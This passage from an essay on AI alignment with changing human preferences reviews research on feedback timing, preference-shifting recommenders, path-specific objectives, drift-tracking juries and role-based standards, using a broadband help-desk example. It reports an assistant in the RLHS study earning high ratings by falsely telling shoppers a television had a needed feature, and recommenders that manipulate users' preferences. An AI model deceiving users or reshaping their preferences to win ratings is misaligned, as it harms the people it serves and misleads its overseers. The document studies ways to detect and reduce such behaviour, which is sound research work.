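All these methods take more resources than a feedback button, so developers need to decide when to use them. Jeon and colleagues suggest asking for whichever type of feedback is expected to provide the most information about the reward, after accounting for people's time and other resources. In their small simulated environments, demonstrations of good behaviour were most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful later.

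The same reasoning favours bringing back an old option when ratings of the current one can't show whether customers gained skill or lowered their expectations. Suppose the company thinks the two explanations are equally likely. In the earlier example, customers would rate the machine 7 in either case, so another thousand ratings of it wouldn't help. But they would rate the returning staff 8 if they had gained skill and 10 if they had lowered their expectations, so a few dozen ratings of the staff could show which explanation is right.

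### Ask again once the outcome is known

A rating can also mislead because the person gives it too early. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that could see the price and features of three products, which the shopper had to ask about. A shopper who needed an 8K television might rate a conversation highly because the assistant had falsely told her that one of the televisions was 8K.

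The researchers trained one version of the assistant on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the judge had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the shopper needed. A larger language model played both the shopper and the judge in training. The researchers then tested the two versions with 200 people, who rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

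| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. An A/B test using only first ratings could hardly have distinguished the two versions.

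The method works because the assistant can change what a shopper expects from a television but not the television itself. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the shopper. Their method also doesn't require real people to make bad purchases. It is less clear whether the method would work for problems that unfold over months, and they acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss long chains of cause and effect.

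Waiting to ask for feedback can make things worse when preferences adapt. In the shopping study, people gave their second rating soon after the first, so their standards had little time to change. If the broadband company waits a year, it will learn whether its repairs lasted, but by then its customers may have stopped expecting much. Later feedback is most useful when enough time has passed for the facts to emerge but people still judge them by the same standard.

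If a long delay is unavoidable, the company could check whether customers' standards have changed by asking them in each survey to rate the same imaginary help desk, where a person answers within four minutes and fixes the fault. Suppose a customer rated that help desk 8 last year and rates it 10 now. Her expectations have probably fallen by about two points, so her rating of 7 for the chatbot equals about 5 on her old scale. This assumes she judges an imaginary service much as she would a real one, which the company could check with the customers who got their phone line back.

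### Penalise changes in the user

A developer can also predict how a system will change users' preferences before releasing it. Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had offered and what users had chosen. The network learned to predict how users' preferences would change, so the researchers could simulate the effect of a recommender nobody had used yet. They needed to assume how preferences lead to choices, but not how preferences change.

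They then trained a recommender to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, r_t(u_t^{\text{rand}})\right)\right].$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is the value that someone with preferences $u$ would place on the item chosen at step $t$. The first term uses the user's preferences at that step, the second uses her initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. If the recommender gets her to love things she would otherwise have disliked, it scores higher on the first term but lower on the other two.

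The simulated users were the ones described earlier, whom the long-horizon recommender had pushed towards more predictable preferences.

| Standard used to score the chosen items | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, trained on predicted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

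The last column is encouraging because a real company would also have to train on predicted users. The large gains in the lower two rows are less surprising, since the penalty rewarded exactly those scores. The penalty also cut the usual measure of engagement by about 30%, a loss that would matter to a company. It treats manipulation and discovery alike, so it would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to music she would be glad to have found.

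Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the system's incentive to change people without penalising every change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

They illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns it 1 point. The short path would earn it 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short path. A path-specific objective instead scores each action $a$ as if the delicate part of the world, $Z$, had developed as it would have done under some default action $\bar a$:

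$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a}).$$

The agent gets no credit for a path it cleared by pushing someone, so it takes the longer path. If the person happens to fall in anyway, the agent can respond by taking the short path.

This would change the result of the ten-period example, in which the machine beat the staff by 68 to 60 because customers' ratings rose once they had adapted. Suppose ratings rose because expectations fell. If the developer marks expectations as delicate and makes the staff the default, the system must score the machine as if customers still expected a quality of 7. The machine then scores 5 per period, or 50 in total, and the staff win. If ratings rose because customers gained skill, the machine drops to 50 only if the developer thinks skill is delicate too. Otherwise it keeps its 68.

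Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But it didn't stop the drift, because even random recommendations changed these users to some extent.

The broadband company would have the same problem. It replaced its staff to save money, and its customers' expectations would fall even if the system gained nothing from lowering them. Removing the incentive to influence people keeps them safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. A penalty on the change itself also covers accidental influence, but it penalizes more of the changes that people would welcome.

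### What to compare with when the old service has gone

Both methods need a baseline, an account of what people's preferences would otherwise have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest getting one by simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freezing preferences as they are now. They consider the first option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the people concerned.

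Freezing preferences is easy, but the result depends on the date. If the company freezes them the month before it replaces its staff, the customer still expects a person to answer within four minutes. If it waits a year, she has given up on that, and a penalty for changing her preferences would count against bringing the staff back, because good service would raise her expectations.

Carroll and colleagues ideally wanted to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available. The researchers couldn't observe this, so their second baseline used random recommendations as a stand-in, which at least removes the recommender's influence over what people see. A help desk has no obvious equivalent, because choosing at random between a person and a chatbot would be just another policy.

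The best solution is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the old service when everyone else moves to the new one, then compare the two groups' preferences. If the company has already closed the phone line, it could look at a rival's customers, though some may have chosen that rival because they wanted human help. The 800 customers with a restored line would also provide a baseline, but their year with the chatbot may have already changed their preferences.

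Even a perfect record of life under the old service would not be a neutral baseline, because the company also chose the four-minute wait, which shaped what people expected. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right baseline depends on the setting and suggests that an AI tutor might be better compared with a human tutor than with no tutor. It also warns that comparing a system against no intervention works badly if people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because helping them may require changing those preferences. Where several baselines are plausible, a developer could score a system against each, as Carroll and colleagues did, and examine cases where the results conflict.

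### Follow preferences as they drift

The opposite approach is to accept that preferences change and keep the system up to date. In non-stationary preference optimisation, developers can do this by giving older comparisons less weight. If a comparison loses 10% of its weight each month, after a year it has $0.9^{12}$, or 28%, of its original weight.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a cheaper way to update a system than retraining it. She worries that a widely used AI with fixed values could hold back moral change, and imagines an AI from 1956 still applying the values of its time.

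Her method first learns a small set of basic reward functions from a large group of people. Each person's preferences are then a weighted mix of these functions:

$$R_n = w_n V,$$

where $V$ contains the shared functions and $w_n$ contains person $n$'s weights. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the AI's possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the system, the developer keeps $V$ fixed, asks new people a few questions and estimates only their weights. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons per person could be enough.

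The jury contains only people recruited within a recent window. If the window covers $\omega$ periods, and the population's preferences move by at most $\delta$ per period, then the jury's distance from the current population is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

The last term is the error from using old opinions. With monthly recruitment and a 13-month window, the average juror joined six months ago, so the jury can be up to $6\delta$ out of date. A shorter window reduces this error but leaves fewer jurors, which increases the sampling error.

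Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral values she specified by hand. The estimated models ranked between 86% and 91% of pairs of answers correctly. On a question about gender equality, each century's jury preferred a different answer. When she mixed the centuries, the 16th-century favourite usually won under two voting rules and the 20th-century favourite under the other two. So the result from a jury that combines people from before and after a change may depend heavily on the voting rule.

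She deliberately does not distinguish between a population changing because its members change their minds and one changing because different people join it. That is reasonable for tracking a society over generations, but for the broadband company, 40 unhappy customers leaving would look the same as 40 people coming to like the chatbot.

Giving recent data more weight can also entrench an adaptation that the system caused. Suppose that 69% of customers' comparisons favoured the staff in the year before the company replaced them, and 35% did in the year after, as people adapted. With equal weights, the two years average 52%, and the staff narrowly win. If each comparison loses 10% of its weight every month, the average falls to about 42%, and the chatbot wins. The company then keeps customers away from the staff for another year, which produces more data from people who have adapted, while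 the older judgements lose still more weight.

Giving recent judgements more weight is right if customers have discovered that the chatbot is better. But if they have only lowered their expectations, the system is treating its own effect on them as evidence of what they want. The weights can't distinguish these cases because they depend only on a judgement's age, not its cause.

The group that kept the old service would help here too. Suppose support for the staff fell by 34 points among customers who moved to the chatbot and by 10 points among those who didn't. The 10 points probably reflect wider changes, such as growing familiarity with AI, and the other 24 are the effect of the move. The company could update the system to reflect the 10-point fall straight away and investigate the other 24 points before acting on them. It could also reserve places on Freedman's jury for people the staff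 still serve.

### Replace the target

All these methods still have the system satisfy some version of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for an AI assistant that helps someone with many things over a long time. Preferences can change because people learn, reflect, drift, adapt to their circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life. If someone has only learned more, the assistant can aim for what she would want if well informed. If she has adapted to bad options, her new preferences needn't be better informed than her old ones, so the assistant can't use that approach to decide which should count.

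They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good assistant, on their account, admits uncertainty about what a person wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another. When she faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it won't help her harm other people. It still has to learn what each user wants, but the standard for good help doesn't depend on how easily that user is pleased.

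For a help desk, the standard might be that it fixes the fault, tells customers about refunds they are owed, and passes them to a person when it can't help. A customer who has given up on speaking to a person might still rate a chatbot 7 when it does none of these. The chatbot would still be doing its job badly, although her rating would be useful information about her.

This is a smaller change in practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that paid raters often judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would enjoy it. Developers already have the tools to train on such judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an ordinary reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. But their argument is philosophical and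 doesn't show that a system trained on role standards would leave its users better off.

*Constructive Alignment* treats how people's preferences develop as part of the alignment target, and proposes five limits on how AI systems may influence those preferences. The last column applies each limit to the broadband company.

| Constraint | What it asks | At the broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Don't set a person's immediate wants against her deeper goals | Don't use small credits to tempt her to drop a complaint she means to pursue |
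| Reflective endorsement | She should be content with what happened when she looks back | A year later, she is glad of the change |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences should stay fairly close to a baseline | She expects about as much as customers who kept the phone line |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate | She doesn't come to believe, wrongly, that staff could never have helped |
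| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | The phone line stays until the company knows who needs it |

Reflective endorsement is weak on its own, because it uses the standards a person has at the end. A customer who has come to expect little would pass it easily. The other constraints are therefore essential, especially bounded influence. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between the preferences people are expected to have under the system and under the baseline, that constraint requires

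$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

As written, the second limit restricts the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With $\delta_{\max}$ at 1, it would allow customers' expectations to fall 0.9 points suddenly, but not 2 points over several years. A limit on size may be more useful for adapted preferences, since people often adapt slowly.

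*Constructive Alignment* also separates what an AI system does from how designers and institutions arrange people's dealings with it. This distinction matters for the broadband company because managers set the forty-minute queue, and retraining the chatbot would not remove it. But the framework is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how much influence to allow.

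### Who chooses the standard?

The main objection to replacing the target is that someone has to choose the new one. A developer that decides what a good assistant does, or how far people's expectations may fall, gains power over its users and may choose whatever suits its business. The broadband company, for example, could easily write a standard for help desks that its own chatbot already meets. This objection is close to the charge of paternalism.

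One reply is that training on satisfaction also involves choosing a standard. The company decided how long the queue would be, when to ask for ratings and whether to count people who had left, and each decision affected which service ranked higher. *Constructive Alignment* argues that such choices are better stated openly so that people can examine them. This is a good reason to publish the standard, but it doesn't determine who should write it.

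Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the people affected should negotiate the standard together. They also suggest giving more weight to those with most at stake, and perhaps all of it to the strongest objector when disagreement is serious. In the earlier example of 100 customers, a machine raised the average rating from 6 to 6.5 while ten people's ratings fell from 6 to 2. Using the average would favour the machine, but giving all the weight to the strongest objector would keep the staff. That rule could also let a few people block a change that helps nearly everyone, so keeping some staff for the ten would usually be a better compromise.

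Public rules can also set a standard. Spain's target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes stays the same when customers get used to waiting longer. Legislators can choose badly too. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, for example, began as a way to protect existing stations from a cheaper rival. But voters and courts can challenge a law more easily than the weights in a reward model.

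Adaptation also affects negotiated standards, because the people who agree on them have lived with the options they were given. Customers who have waited forty minutes for years might think twenty is generous. Any panel that sets the standard should therefore include people who have recently had something better, such as the customers who got their phone line back.
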